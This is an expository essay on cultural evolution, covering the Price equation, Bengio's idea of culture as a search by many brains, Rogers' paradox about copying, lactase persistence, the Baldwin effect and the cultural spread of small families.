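Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, reports a broad consensus that learning both preserves and transforms culture, and that some of the dispute comes from studying culture at different scales of time and space. Some real disagreement remains. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that people pass on culture mainly through argument, communication and selective trust, and that faithful reproduction need not be the purpose of any of these.

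Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose share of the population tends to grow, so culture moves towards its attractors by definition. Calling a type an attractor therefore doesn't explain why it spreads. The explanation has to come from something that a researcher can examine separately, such as colour vision or the sounds of Hawaiian.

### Counting an idea's parents

Nettle's further objection applies to the Price equation itself. The equation requires two sets of individuals, with influence running only from the first to the second, and the links between them must be countable. But one scientist might suggest a theory, a second draft a paper about it, the first find a flaw in the draft, and the second change the theory. Each has then influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor. The standard models avoid this problem by assuming that a person acquires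 each trait only once.

For some traits this assumption is reasonable. Children learn the sounds of their native language early, without debating them, and mostly keep them for life. But people revise their moral and political views for decades in conversation with others who are revising theirs. A populist policy may win many supporters on first hearing and lose them after an hour's argument, so its cultural fitness depends on when someone counts its supporters. Nettle therefore considers "inheritance" at best an idealization of how culture works. In an earlier essay in *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) attributed the problem to the variety of culture, because some cases resemble genetic inheritance much more closely than others.

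Tracking performances instead of people avoids this problem, since today's performance can't influence yesterday's. But a singer may draw on hundreds of earlier performances, as well as films and street noise, and a performance with that many sources has no useful family tree. It can also be unclear what counts as a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who copies a line of a song must use the same key, words and emphasis. This question doesn't arise for genes because DNA has definite units.

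*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025) addresses part of the problem. Its version of the equation allows for degrees of influence and for people who are both sources and followers, as they are on social media. But researchers still have to measure how strongly each person influenced every other person, which, according to the paper, will often be difficult.

### What would culture maximize?

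Natural selection on genes has a standard candidate, genetic fitness. For culture, researchers have proposed several, and each would rise only under certain conditions.

To work out when culture might raise genetic fitness, Nettle applies the Price equation to the trait of doing whatever leads to the most descendants in the present environment. The selection term is the variation in this trait multiplied by a slope, which measures how people's influence on learners changes with the trait. The slope is positive if people imitate those who survive and prosper, and negative if the careers that bring influence lead people to have fewer children. The transmission term can also raise genetic fitness, because people reshape customs to suit tastes that evolved when those tastes helped their ancestors. That increase would be due mostly to earlier selection on genes. Nettle thinks much of the argument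 between cultural evolutionists and evolutionary psychologists is about which term is larger.

Cultural fitness is the closest parallel to the genetic case. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Selection therefore always pushes a population towards whatever attracted the most learners in that round. This is the best mathematical reason for calling selection an optimizer. The average number of learners per singer need not rise, though. In Nettle's simulations it is always five, because every newcomer learns from five singers. Selection favours the ability to attract learners, but biased copying can undo the gain, as it did when prestigious singers taught difficult songs to forgetful pupils.

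A third candidate is the success of groups. Suppose that 80% of people in one village share their food and 20% do in another village of the same size. The first village prospers and grows to three quarters of the combined population. This alone would raise the overall share of sharers from 50% to 65%. If sharing also falls by 10 percentage points within each village, because people notice that their selfish neighbours eat better, the overall figure is 55%. Sharing spreads in this example only because the first village's faster growth outweighs the decline within each village.

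The first village might have grown because its children survived or because outsiders adopted its customs. In *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, Micheletti (2020) criticizes theories of cultural group selection for not separating selection through biological fitness from selection through cultural fitness.

Attraction theory suggests that culture might optimize ease of learning, or more broadly fit with human minds. Claidière and colleagues ask whether attraction maximizes anything in the way that selection maximizes genetic fitness, but they offer no equally general result. They expect culture to look well designed for the mental abilities that use it, since those abilities shape it each time someone learns. But ease can't be the only measure, because people learn songs more complex than a single repeated note, and Netsilik boys learned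 to hunt seals at breathing holes even though it would have been much easier not to.

Culture is therefore an optimizer in the broad sense for particular traits over particular periods. All three of Nettle's populations moved steadily towards songs that are easier to learn, including the one in which selection worked against this change. But culture as a whole does not reliably raise any single measure.

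### Culture as a search by many brains

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a more ambitious answer in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012). He supposes that a brain learns by making small adjustments to the connections between its cells, each of which slightly reduces its errors on average. Such a learner can get stuck in a local minimum, a state that no small change can improve, just as a ball rolling downhill can stop in the first hollow even though there is a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge.

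The evidence comes from artificial neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training. In the experiments Bengio describes, networks that started from different random settings each reached a different solution. When researchers first trained each layer separately, the networks reached better solutions, which networks without this step never reached. Without it, adding layers could make performance worse. Bengio reasons that abstract ideas also need many layers of processing in the brain, so a person is unlikely to discover them alone.

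Other people can help by giving hints. Suppose an adult and a child look at the same scene, and the adult says "dog". The child's brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear, so it now has to predict the word too, and for that it needs some internal representation of dogs. The hint changes the problem the brain is solving, so the brain may be able to improve from a state where it was previously stuck. This doesn't require copying the connections of one brain into another, which would be impossible.

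This explains how an idea spreads but not where it came from. To explain where ideas come from, Bengio treats culture as a parallel search, in which many brains start from different places and learners take up the better ideas. Adding searchers doesn't help enough, since ten times as many will find a good solution at most about ten times as fast. The larger gain comes from combining ideas. Suppose designing a harpoon involves 20 yes-or-no decisions, which allow 1,048,576 possible designs. If ten decisions concern only the head and ten only the line, one hunter can look for the best head among 1,024 while another looks for the best line among 1,024, and a third can put the two together. In practice the parts affect each other, as Bengio acknowledges, so the saving is smaller.

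Ideas also have an advantage over genes here. A child inherits a parent's good and bad genes together, whereas people can adopt a colleague's best idea and ignore the rest. They can also improve the idea, so a half-finished one may be worth passing on.

Bengio puts all this together as four levels of adaptation:

| Level | Time it takes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Hundreds of thousands of years or more | Genes |
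| Cultural evolution | Dozens to thousands of years | Ideas in circulation |
| Individual learning | Minutes to days | Connections in one brain |
| Inference | A split second to seconds | The current state of mind, as it fits itself to what the person perceives |

The first three match the levels of dual inheritance theory. The fourth covers recognizing a seal's breathing hole without learning anything new.

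Bengio presents the theory as a set of hypotheses that still need testing. One part of his case has weakened since 2012 because engineers now routinely train much deeper networks from random starting points. The theory also depends on learners choosing ideas that help them understand the world, and Bengio concedes in a footnote that some ideas spread by exploiting human weaknesses without benefiting anyone. By the logic of the Price equation, selection favours whatever attracts learners, so culture will produce better ways of understanding the world only to the extent that these also attract learners or that people correct errors as they learn.

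### One equation for selection and learning

The idea that evolution, culture and learning are all forms of search has some mathematical backing. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and arrives at

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever is changing, such as the average trait in a population or the weights of a neural network. The force f is how steeply performance rises as θ changes. The metric M determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias b is change from other sources, and ξ is random noise.

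For the three singers, M is 2/3, the variance of their scores. They attract 0.5, 0.5 and 2 times the average number of learners, so popularity rises by 0.75 for each extra point of complexity, and f is 0.75. Multiplying M by f gives the 0.5 that came from selection. The learners' forgetfulness makes b −0.8, and there is no noise.

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, has the same form. It repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces error fastest. The slope of the error provides f, and M is the size of the step. Adam, a popular refinement, adjusts the step for each number separately and adds momentum from earlier steps, which counts as bias. Frank also includes Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence. Competing hypotheses take the place of singers, and each gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted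 the data.

Because of this similarity, a result about one process can suggest something about another. In evolution, for example, M is the amount of variation in the population, so selective copying stops once that variation runs out.

But the equation can't show that culture is an optimizer. Frank writes that it is "not an empirical hypothesis", since it only divides change into parts. A population that changed purely by luck would fit it too. "Fitness" in the equation records which types became more common, and it need not match any independent standard of performance. Better performers have low fitness if something prevents them from spreading. A programmer who runs gradient descent has written down the error to be reduced, but nobody has done that for culture, so researchers have to find out by observation what it improves, if anything. The shared form also doesn't support the view of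 Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, that natural selection itself operates in genes, brains and culture alike.

Frank identifies a difference between genes and culture that matters for any search with an outer and an inner loop. In a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one string is useful. A random string has about one chance in a million of being right. Each individual spends its life trying random changes to its string, and those that find the right one leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the string their parent was born with, not the one it discovered. Even so, individuals born closer to the right string find it more often, so selection can favor strings that are partly right, whereas without learning it could favor only the exact string.

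If individuals could pass on the string they ended up with, a single discovery would be available to the whole next generation. Frank compares this to cultural inheritance. A population that passes on discoveries gets better at the particular problem it faces, whereas selection produces better learners when individuals cannot pass on what they discover.

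## Why did genes build copying brains, and how has culture changed genes?

If copying takes little time and effort, natural selection should favour genes for it. A boy who imitates a good harpoon, for example, avoids years of failed designs. But Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that genes for copying can spread through most of a population without raising its average genetic fitness.

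### Rogers' paradox

Rogers imagined a species whose genes make each member either an individual learner or a copier. Individual learners study the environment and always find the right behaviour, which adds b to their genetic fitness. The time, energy or risk involved in finding it lowers their fitness by c, so their net gain is b − c. (A rat that tries every new food will sometimes eat poison.) Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. Their average gain is bq, where q is the chance that the behaviour they copy is still right.

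In a common version of the model, the environment changes with probability u in each generation, and a change makes every existing behaviour wrong. A copied behaviour is right only if the environment has stayed the same and the person who served as the model had it right. If s is the share of copiers, that person is an individual learner with probability 1 − s. Otherwise it is another copier, who is right with probability q. Once q has settled down, this means

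q = (1 − u)(1 − s + sq)

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − s)/(1 − (1 − u)s)

Suppose that u is 0.1 and c is 0.3b. Individual learners earn 0.7b whatever anyone else does. The first copier almost certainly imitates an individual learner and earns 0.9b, so genes for copying spread. As copiers become more common, they increasingly imitate each other, and more of them end up with behavior that was learned before the environment last changed. Copiers earn 0.82b when they make up half the population and 0.47b when they make up 90%. The two kinds earn the same when 74% of the population are copiers. Above that share individual learners leave more descendants, and below it copiers do, so the share stays near 74%.

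Everyone then earns 0.7b on average, exactly what they would earn if nobody could copy. The population puts much less effort into learning, but 22% of its members now do the wrong thing, whereas nobody did before, and this loss cancels the saving. Researchers call this result Rogers' paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, consider it paradoxical only in that it violates many researchers' intuitions. Selection favours whichever kind of learner is currently doing better, and a copier does well by using information that somebody else worked to get.

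Rogers was arguing against the claim that culture must generally raise genetic fitness because natural selection produced the capacity for it. He thought it obvious that human culture does raise fitness, and the model doesn't show otherwise. If he was right, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

### Ways out of the paradox

In a 1995 paper on this paradox, Boyd and Richerson concluded that culture raises average fitness only if it makes a population better at producing useful information, as well as making that information easier to acquire. Helping copiers choose whom to copy may not be enough. Ladas, Kavadias and Hutchison-Krupat (2023) report in *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* that Boyd and Richerson found the paradox persisted when copiers could tell who was an individual learner.

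It disappears if people can choose when to copy. A hunter who happens to see a wounded polar bear and the tracks it leaves can learn to recognise such tracks with little effort, but most hunters never get that chance. Suppose that learning alone subtracts 0.1b half of the time and 0.5b the other half, so the average is still 0.3b. People who learn alone when it subtracts 0.1b and copy when it would subtract 0.5b end up with 0.86b on average, compared with 0.7b for people who always learn alone.

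Culture also lets small improvements accumulate. Boyd and colleagues use the example of a bow, whose length, width, taper and curve all affect how well it shoots. A small random change to a fairly good bow improves it about half the time, while a large change seldom does. Archers who learn from others can start from an already improved bow instead of a poor first guess, so progress isn't lost when an archer dies. They can also combine the best parts of different bows.

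Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a simpler strategy. A critical social learner copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns individually only if it doesn't. With the numbers used above, and if checking has no cost, a population of critical social learners earns 0.97b on average, because they incur the cost of learning only in the one generation in ten when the environment has changed. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating the evolution of social learning, simulates competition between this strategy and the other two in a population of 10,000. Critical social learners almost take over, even though individual learning succeeds only half the time there.

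Enquist and colleagues found that critical learners can keep the other strategies from spreading unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than learning alone does. Critical learning also requires people to notice that something has failed. A Tukanoan woman can taste at once whether manioc is bitter, but she can't easily check whether it will slowly poison her family over several years, so critical learners would keep a recipe that leaves the poison in or abandon one that removes it.

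Even people who can use both methods may copy too much. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) models players looking for the one slot machine that pays well, which changes from time to time. A player who doesn't know the good machine has a fixed probability of copying someone who does, and otherwise searches at random. If copying is sufficiently more reliable than searching, the stable mixture of the two beats pure individual learning, so the paradox disappears. But players in the stable mixture copy more often than would be best for the group, because searchers get no reward for helping those who later copy their discoveries.

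*Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* (Aoki and Feldman, 2014) reviews eleven models, eight of which bear on the paradox. The paradox always appears in two of these eight, never in two others, and only under some settings in the remaining four. In one of those four, the environment switches regularly between two states, such as hot and cold, so an outdated behaviour becomes right again after the next switch. A population of only copiers can then be stable and do better than individual learners would. Ladas and colleagues found another exception. When individuals can't be sure of getting the time or food they need to learn, a population that includes copiers usually has higher average fitness, because copiers leave more for those who learn alone.

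Deffner and McElreath, however, gave their simulated population a realistic mix of ages, and the paradox remained. Their model did show a benefit of copying adults. If the right behaviour helps people survive, older people are more likely to have it, even if nobody can tell who does. In one comparison, 98% of the population became copiers when the right behaviour improved survival, but 38% did when it only led to more children.

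With so many exceptions, the paradox describes human culture poorly, but it is still a useful warning about any population in which easy copying replaces the work of finding things out. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* that researchers looked for what Rogers had left out because his result was so surprising, and that an equally oversimplified model with a plausible result might have gone unchallenged.

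Culture is useful, yet few animals accumulate it. Rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses all learn from one another, but mostly things that each could discover alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) suggest that the abilities needed for cumulative culture are hard to evolve when rare. The first animal able to imitate a complicated technique would gain little, because its companions would have none to imitate. Selection can maintain the ability much more easily once many animals have it and useful techniques have built up.

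### Fast and slow environments

The first copier in Rogers' model does better than individual learners only if (1 − u)b > b − c, which means u < c/b. If individual learning uses up 30% of the benefit of the right behaviour, copying can't spread in an environment that changes in more than 30% of generations, because copied information would go out of date too quickly.

If the environment changes very slowly, genes can supply the behaviour directly and nobody has to learn it. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (2023) therefore places social learning at intermediate rates of change, too fast for genes to track but slow enough for the previous generation's habits to remain useful. Rogers calculated that for 90% of a population to copy while its behaviour still had a correlation of 0.9 with the environment, the environment would have to change only once every 162 generations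 on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. In an environment that stable, selection might well favour inborn behaviour instead.

Different problems change at different speeds, so one person can rely on all three sources. Seals have always needed to breathe. The best way to catch one with local materials may stay the same for centuries, but a hunter has to find out which hole it will use tonight. Rogers thought this might explain why models that ignore culture did well at predicting which foods the Aché, a foraging people of Paraguay, chose to collect. The supply of each food may change too quickly for tradition to be much of a guide. He expected the same models to do badly with hunting techniques, which are easier to copy than to invent and don't soon become obsolete.

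The ice age climate may have been the right sort of unstable. In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, Richerson and Boyd discuss the proposal that climate fluctuations drove the evolution of human anatomy and thought, but they complain that supporters of the proposal haven't specified how. Most other species went through the same climate without acquiring cumulative culture, so instability can't be the whole explanation.

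### Milk

Culture can also change genes, and the best-known example is the ability to digest milk. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the main sugar in milk. According to *The Importance of Lactose in the Human Diet*, production falls by at least 90% after weaning in about 65% of people. If they drink much milk as adults, the lactose reaches the colon undigested and bacteria ferment it there, which often causes cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. The rest keep producing lactase for life, a trait called lactase persistence.

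In Europeans, lactase persistence comes mainly from a change to one letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and a person needs only one copy of the changed version. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* lists four other changes in the same stretch of DNA that have this effect in Arab and African populations. Chance is unlikely to explain why these separate mutations all became common within about 10,000 years in populations that kept milk animals.

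Europeans began dairying before the lactase persistence allele became common among them. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the European allele was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe. They simulated the spread of farming, dairying and the allele across the continent and compared the results with the allele's distribution today. In the best-fitting simulations, selection for the allele began about 7,500 years ago among dairy farmers somewhere between the central Balkans and central Europe. The allele was common in central Europe by the Middle Ages, and today 71% to 80% of people in Germany and Austria have at least one copy.

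This selection was very strong, with estimates of the advantage typically between 5% and 10% per generation. Suppose one copy of the gene in a thousand is the new version, and carriers raise 5% more children than other people. The new version will then take about 160 generations, or 4,000 years, to make up half of all copies. With a 10% advantage it will take half as long. Culture can spread much faster, since a farmer could have learned to milk a cow from a neighbour in a morning.

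The traditional explanation for the advantage was that people who could digest milk were better fed. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (Stock and Wells, 2023) points to milk's extra calories and protein, and to signs that milk drinkers grew larger. On this view, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) tested this idea by comparing milk use over 9,000 years with the spread of the allele in ancient DNA. It mapped milk use from about 7,000 traces of animal fat in pottery from more than 550 sites.

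The amount of milk people used didn't help explain the allele's spread. A model in which selection rose and fell with milk use did no better than one with constant selection. People had used milk widely since farming began, but the allele first appears in the DNA record around 4700 BC and didn't become common until about 1000 BC. Many Europeans must therefore have drunk milk for thousands of years without being able to digest it properly. Many still do. Among the half a million people in UK Biobank, a British health database, those with the allele drank only slightly more milk than those without it and weren't consistently healthier.

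Evershed's team proposed that milk became dangerous to people without the allele mainly when hunger or disease had already weakened them. A healthy adult can tolerate the diarrhoea it causes, but someone who is starving or has an infection can die from it. The team had no direct record of famines and epidemics, so they used substitutes, including sharp changes in population size, the density of settlement and the use of wild animals. These predicted the allele's spread better than milk use did. According to a University of Exeter statement (2022), people without the allele would have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years. The evidence is indirect, because crowded settlements and unstable populations differ from others in many ways besides hunger and disease, but the proposal fits the allele's late rise much better than nutrition alone does.

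Dairying doesn't always lead to lactase persistence. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy but lack the trait. *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (Callaway, 2022) reports that researchers still can't fully explain why milk drinking is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where the trait has never been common. Fermentation may be part of the answer, because the microbes that turn milk into yoghurt or cheese use up much of the lactose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* suggests that some people's gut bacteria may help too. Culture can thus create a problem for the body and also remove it, and genes change only if enough of the problem remains.

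### The Baldwin effect

Dairying changed which physical traits helped people survive and reproduce. Learning can also guide genetic evolution when the environment stays the same, as the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed in 1896. Individuals born with more of a useful behavior have less to learn and leave more offspring, so over many generations genes may come to supply part of what earlier generations had to learn.

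Frank's example of the 20 ones and zeros simplifies a simulation in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), which demonstrated this Baldwin effect. The original had 1,000 individuals, each with 20 genes that specified connections in a simple brain. A gene could be right, wrong or open, and learning set the connection if the gene was open. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. As in Frank's version, only a complete set of 20 right connections was useful, and parents passed on the genes they were born with.

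Each individual had 1,000 attempts, and on each one it guessed all its open connections at random. If it found the right combination, it stopped and kept it. Fitness ranged from 1 for an individual that never succeeded to about 20 for one that was correct from the start, and earlier success gave higher fitness.

Without learning, even an individual born by chance with the right set of genes would not have passed it on intact, because mating would have broken it up. Learning gave anyone who had no wrong genes a chance to guess the remaining connections. In the first generation that was about three individuals in a thousand, and those with more right genes had fewer connections to guess, so they tended to succeed sooner. Wrong genes almost vanished within about 20 generations, and right ones became much more common.

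Many genes were still open at the end of the simulation, because an individual with only a few connections left to guess finds them so quickly that fixing one more genetically would barely improve its fitness. Learning had made selection possible, but it later weakened it. Hinton and Nowlan had also chosen a problem where selection alone doesn't work. When nearly correct solutions also improve fitness, selection can work without learning, and learning can slow genetic change by allowing individuals with poor genes to do as well as those with good ones.

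Culture should weaken selection even more. If children can copy the answer, it hardly matters how many connections their genes got right. Fermentation may have weakened selection for lactose digestion among Central Asian herders in a similar way. But genes can also make copying easier, so culture could still favour brains that learn a language faster or pay more attention to skilled people.

### Who holds the leash?

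The inherited biases that form Lumsden and Wilson's leash can be small. In the formula for content bias, a B of 0.02 is a preference hardly anybody would notice, but it spreads a custom from 10% to 90% of the population in about 220 rounds of copying. In *Promethean Fire*, their 1983 book for general readers, Lumsden and Wilson argued that such biases explain many universal features of human behaviour, and that the interaction of genes and culture caused the human brain to grow rapidly. A sceptical reviewer in The New York Review of Books called this style of evolution "unexceptional, and scarcely new" and criticised how much they tried to explain with it.

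In Rogers' model, the length of the leash depends on how much fitness people lose by learning for themselves. If copying doesn't reduce fitness, the correlation between behaviour and the environment is (1 − c/b)/(1 − u). With the numbers used earlier it is 0.78, so people mostly do what would raise their genetic fitness. If learning alone uses up 90% of the benefit, the correlation drops to 0.11, and behaviour can drift far from what would raise fitness before the copiers' losses stop them from spreading. Genes should therefore constrain culture tightly where people can easily check what they have copied, and loosely where they can't.

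Culture can override inherited tastes, as it has with chilli peppers. The plants evolved a chemical that causes pain and keeps mammals from eating them. Babies and other primates dislike it, and researchers have failed to give rats a taste for chillies by rewarding them. Yet people learn to reinterpret the pain as pleasure by watching others enjoy chillies. Boyd and colleagues think that chillies protected people in the Americas from germs in meat. If so, culture improved survival by overriding an inherited dislike. Culture could also override tastes in ways that spread habits that reduce genetic fitness, and small families are the usual example.

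Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine believe that culture now leads genes rather than following them. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they argued that culture has become better than genes at adapting people to new conditions, and that this advantage grows over time. They developed the argument in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025). When people face a new problem, culture usually solves it before genes can respond, which leaves less for natural selection to act on. Glasses correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. Because hospitals and schools belong to groups, Waring and Wood expect people's survival to depend more and more on their group's culture and less on their own genes. They describe a transition that could end with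 groups, held together by culture, as the main units of human evolution.

The first half of this argument is fairly convincing, but the second half needs more evidence. Surgery that saves mothers with narrow pelvises during childbirth weakens selection against that trait, but it doesn't make a society anything like an organism. People also move between groups, bringing customs with them, and belong to several groups at once. Genes can still respond to cultural change, as they did to dairying, though this may take thousands of years.

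The whole case depends on culture changing faster than genes. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared rates of change in human technologies, as preserved in the archaeological record, with rates of change in animals' bodies. A standard unit for these rates is the darwin, which measures proportional change per million years. If a style of pot widens from 20 to 22 centimetres in a century, it changes at about 950 darwins, while a species whose teeth grow by the same proportion in 100,000 years changes at about 1 darwin.

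These figures can't be compared directly, because rates look slower when researchers measure them over longer periods. If a style of pot gets 10% wider in one century and returns to its original width in the next, its measured rate of change is high for each century but zero over the two together. Perreault found this pattern in technology, as others had in biology, and it partly explains why recent culture seems to change so fast. Technology still changed faster than bodies after he allowed for the length of the period, and also after he allowed for some animals breeding much faster than others. Culture lets a long-lived species change as fast as normally only short-lived ones can.

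Perreault's data come from objects that survive in the ground, so we can't use them to tell how fast moral beliefs or marriage customs change. The data may also exaggerate the typical rate of change, because archaeologists pay special attention to styles that changed quickly, which are useful for dating sites. And the changes measured, such as pots getting wider, aren't necessarily improvements. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich make the stronger claim that culture creates useful tools much faster than genes create useful bodily features. The size of this difference also matters for debates about AI, where some writers use the speed of culture to predict what AI systems might do.

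### Did culture build the copying brain?

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture supplies the ability to copy as well as what people copy, whereas the account so far has attributed that ability to genes. In her view, genes gave humans fairly modest advantages over other apes, such as greater tolerance of one another, more interest in faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory. Children then acquire imitation, language and the ability to think about other minds through social experience. Heyes calls these abilities gadgets because culture shapes them much as it shapes tools.

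Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have built a reading system into the brain. Yet in people who learn to read, a particular region on the left side of the brain comes to specialise in written words. Someone who didn't know where reading came from might take it for an inborn ability.

Heyes thinks that imitation develops in a similar way. To copy a smile, a baby has to connect the sight of somebody else's face with the feeling of moving its own, which it can't see. It could learn the connection from mirrors and from adults who constantly imitate babies. In experiments by Heyes and colleagues, people usually opened their hand faster when they saw another hand open than when they saw it close. This tendency disappeared after they were trained to do the opposite of what they saw.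 An inborn mechanism might have been harder to retrain, although evolution can build mechanisms that adjust to experience.

Language is a harder case for Heyes. Children everywhere learn it early and with little instruction, and many linguists doubt that general learning abilities are enough to explain this. Scott-Phillips (2022) agrees with Heyes that researchers have been too quick to assume genetic adaptations for culture, and points out that people can tend to copy prestigious people even if natural selection didn't favor that tendency. But Scott-Phillips gives evolved social abilities a larger role than Heyes does, especially the open-ended communication that lets information spread through human groups.

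If Heyes is even partly right, culture affects how people learn as well as what they learn. The share of copiers in Rogers' model could then change without anyone being born or dying, as parents and teachers train children to imitate or to question. A habit of questioning one's elders, for example, could spread through a school in a few years. *Model 18*, like Rogers, treats learning strategies as genetic for simplicity, but acknowledges the alternative.

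## What happens when culture lowers genetic fitness?

A custom that reduces family size can still spread if the people who follow it attract enough learners from other families to make up for the children they don't have.

Suppose that 10% of adults prefer small families. They raise 1.6 children on average, while everybody else raises 2. But they have more time for teaching and public life, so each of them attracts 30% more learners from outside the family than other adults. Half of all young people take their preference from a parent, and 8.2% of that half have a parent who prefers small families. The other half learn from an adult outside the family, and 12.6% of them learn from somebody who prefers small families. As a result, 10.4% of the next generation have the preference, and the share keeps rising slowly until it reaches 83%. If three quarters of young people, rather than half, learned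 from a parent, the share would drop to 9.3% in one generation and eventually to zero.

While the preference is still rare, it spreads if

(1 − A)g > Ac

where A is the share of young people who learn from a parent, c is the fraction by which the preference reduces the number of children, and g is the fraction by which it increases the number of outside learners. In the first example the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.10. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible real case. Priests have no children, so c is 1, and if A is one half they need more than twice as many outside learners as other adults.

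Two chromosomes in the same body rarely conflict like this, because each normally has the same chance of reaching any given child, so a change that helps one spread also helps the other. But genes and culture are passed on by different routes, and Boyd and Richerson model them as players in a game. Each changes until no further change of its own would raise its own kind of fitness. This point is called a Nash equilibrium, and here it usually isn't the best outcome for either side. In these models, culture as a whole can't lower genetic fitness, because selection would then remove the capacity for it. But a harmful custom can persist if the same capacity also gives people enough useful ones.

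### The fall in family size

Over the past 200 years, people with very different religions, languages and economies have come to limit their families to about two children or fewer, as Colleran (2016) describes in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries, including South Korea at 0.75, were below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable without migration.

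Births can fall without reducing the number of descendants. In Finland, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, mothers had an average of about two children who became parents themselves. That average stayed about the same for a century, presumably because more children survived as births fell. Even so, women who had more births than their neighbours generally also had more children who became parents.

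Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether small families increase genetic fitness in later generations, since a few well-educated children might produce more grandchildren than many poor ones. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009. They estimated each person's fitness from the number of living descendants, how closely related these were, and how many more children each descendant could expect to have. Fitness rose linearly with the number of children a person had, with no sign that a moderate number was best. People had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized fitness.

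The trade-off does appear in harder conditions. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used two centuries of family records and found that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports that in pre-industrial Finland, extra births kept adding grandchildren for landowning families but not for landless ones. Having fewer children may therefore have been a good strategy for some poor families in the past, but small families became the norm in rich societies, where the Swedish evidence is a better guide.

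### Why did people start having fewer children?

One explanation for low fertility is that evolved drives no longer lead to as many children. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and status but not for a particular number of children, and modern contraception lets them have sex without the children. Colleran notes that hardly anyone has modelled this idea. Modern contraception can't be the full explanation, since withdrawal, which needs no technology, was important in many fertility declines. People also need a reason to limit births. In sub-Saharan Africa, those who use contraceptives often have more children than those who don't.

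Economists since Gary Becker have explained small families by arguing that parents value how well their children do as well as how many they have (*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* traces the idea). The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan adds that in a modern labour market parents can keep investing in a child's skills almost without limit. The Uppsala records support this. Children from families with seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two, and they were much less likely to go to university. Having few siblings helped most when the parents were already well off. In Kaplan's account, parents may make this investment even if it doesn't bring them more grandchildren. People evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving descendants, and they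 still strive for them although this is no longer the case.

This is the best-supported motive, but it doesn't fully explain how the change spread. Fertility usually falls first in educated groups, then in neighbouring groups at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially those that share a language or religion. That pattern suggests people were also learning from each other.

Richerson and Boyd attribute the spread of small families to prestige. People who put off having children are more likely to get influential jobs, which require long training. Others then imitate these people, including by having small families. Teachers are well placed to spread this way of life because they recommend education to other people's children and show by example where it leads. In one model that Colleran reviews, a preference for small families can spread even against strong natural selection,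 as long as people learn enough from their peers and don't conform too closely to the existing norm. But such models typically assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they can't explain how family size began to fall.

The field evidence for prestige's role in lowering fertility is mixed. Richerson and Boyd's favourite exception, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, is the Amish and the Hutterites, who are fairly wealthy but restrict outside influences and still have large families. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, found that family sizes within communities became more alike. This is consistent with neighbours influencing one another, but neighbours also share schools and employers. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception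 in Rural Ethiopia* found that copying prestigious friends did not explain who took up contraception.

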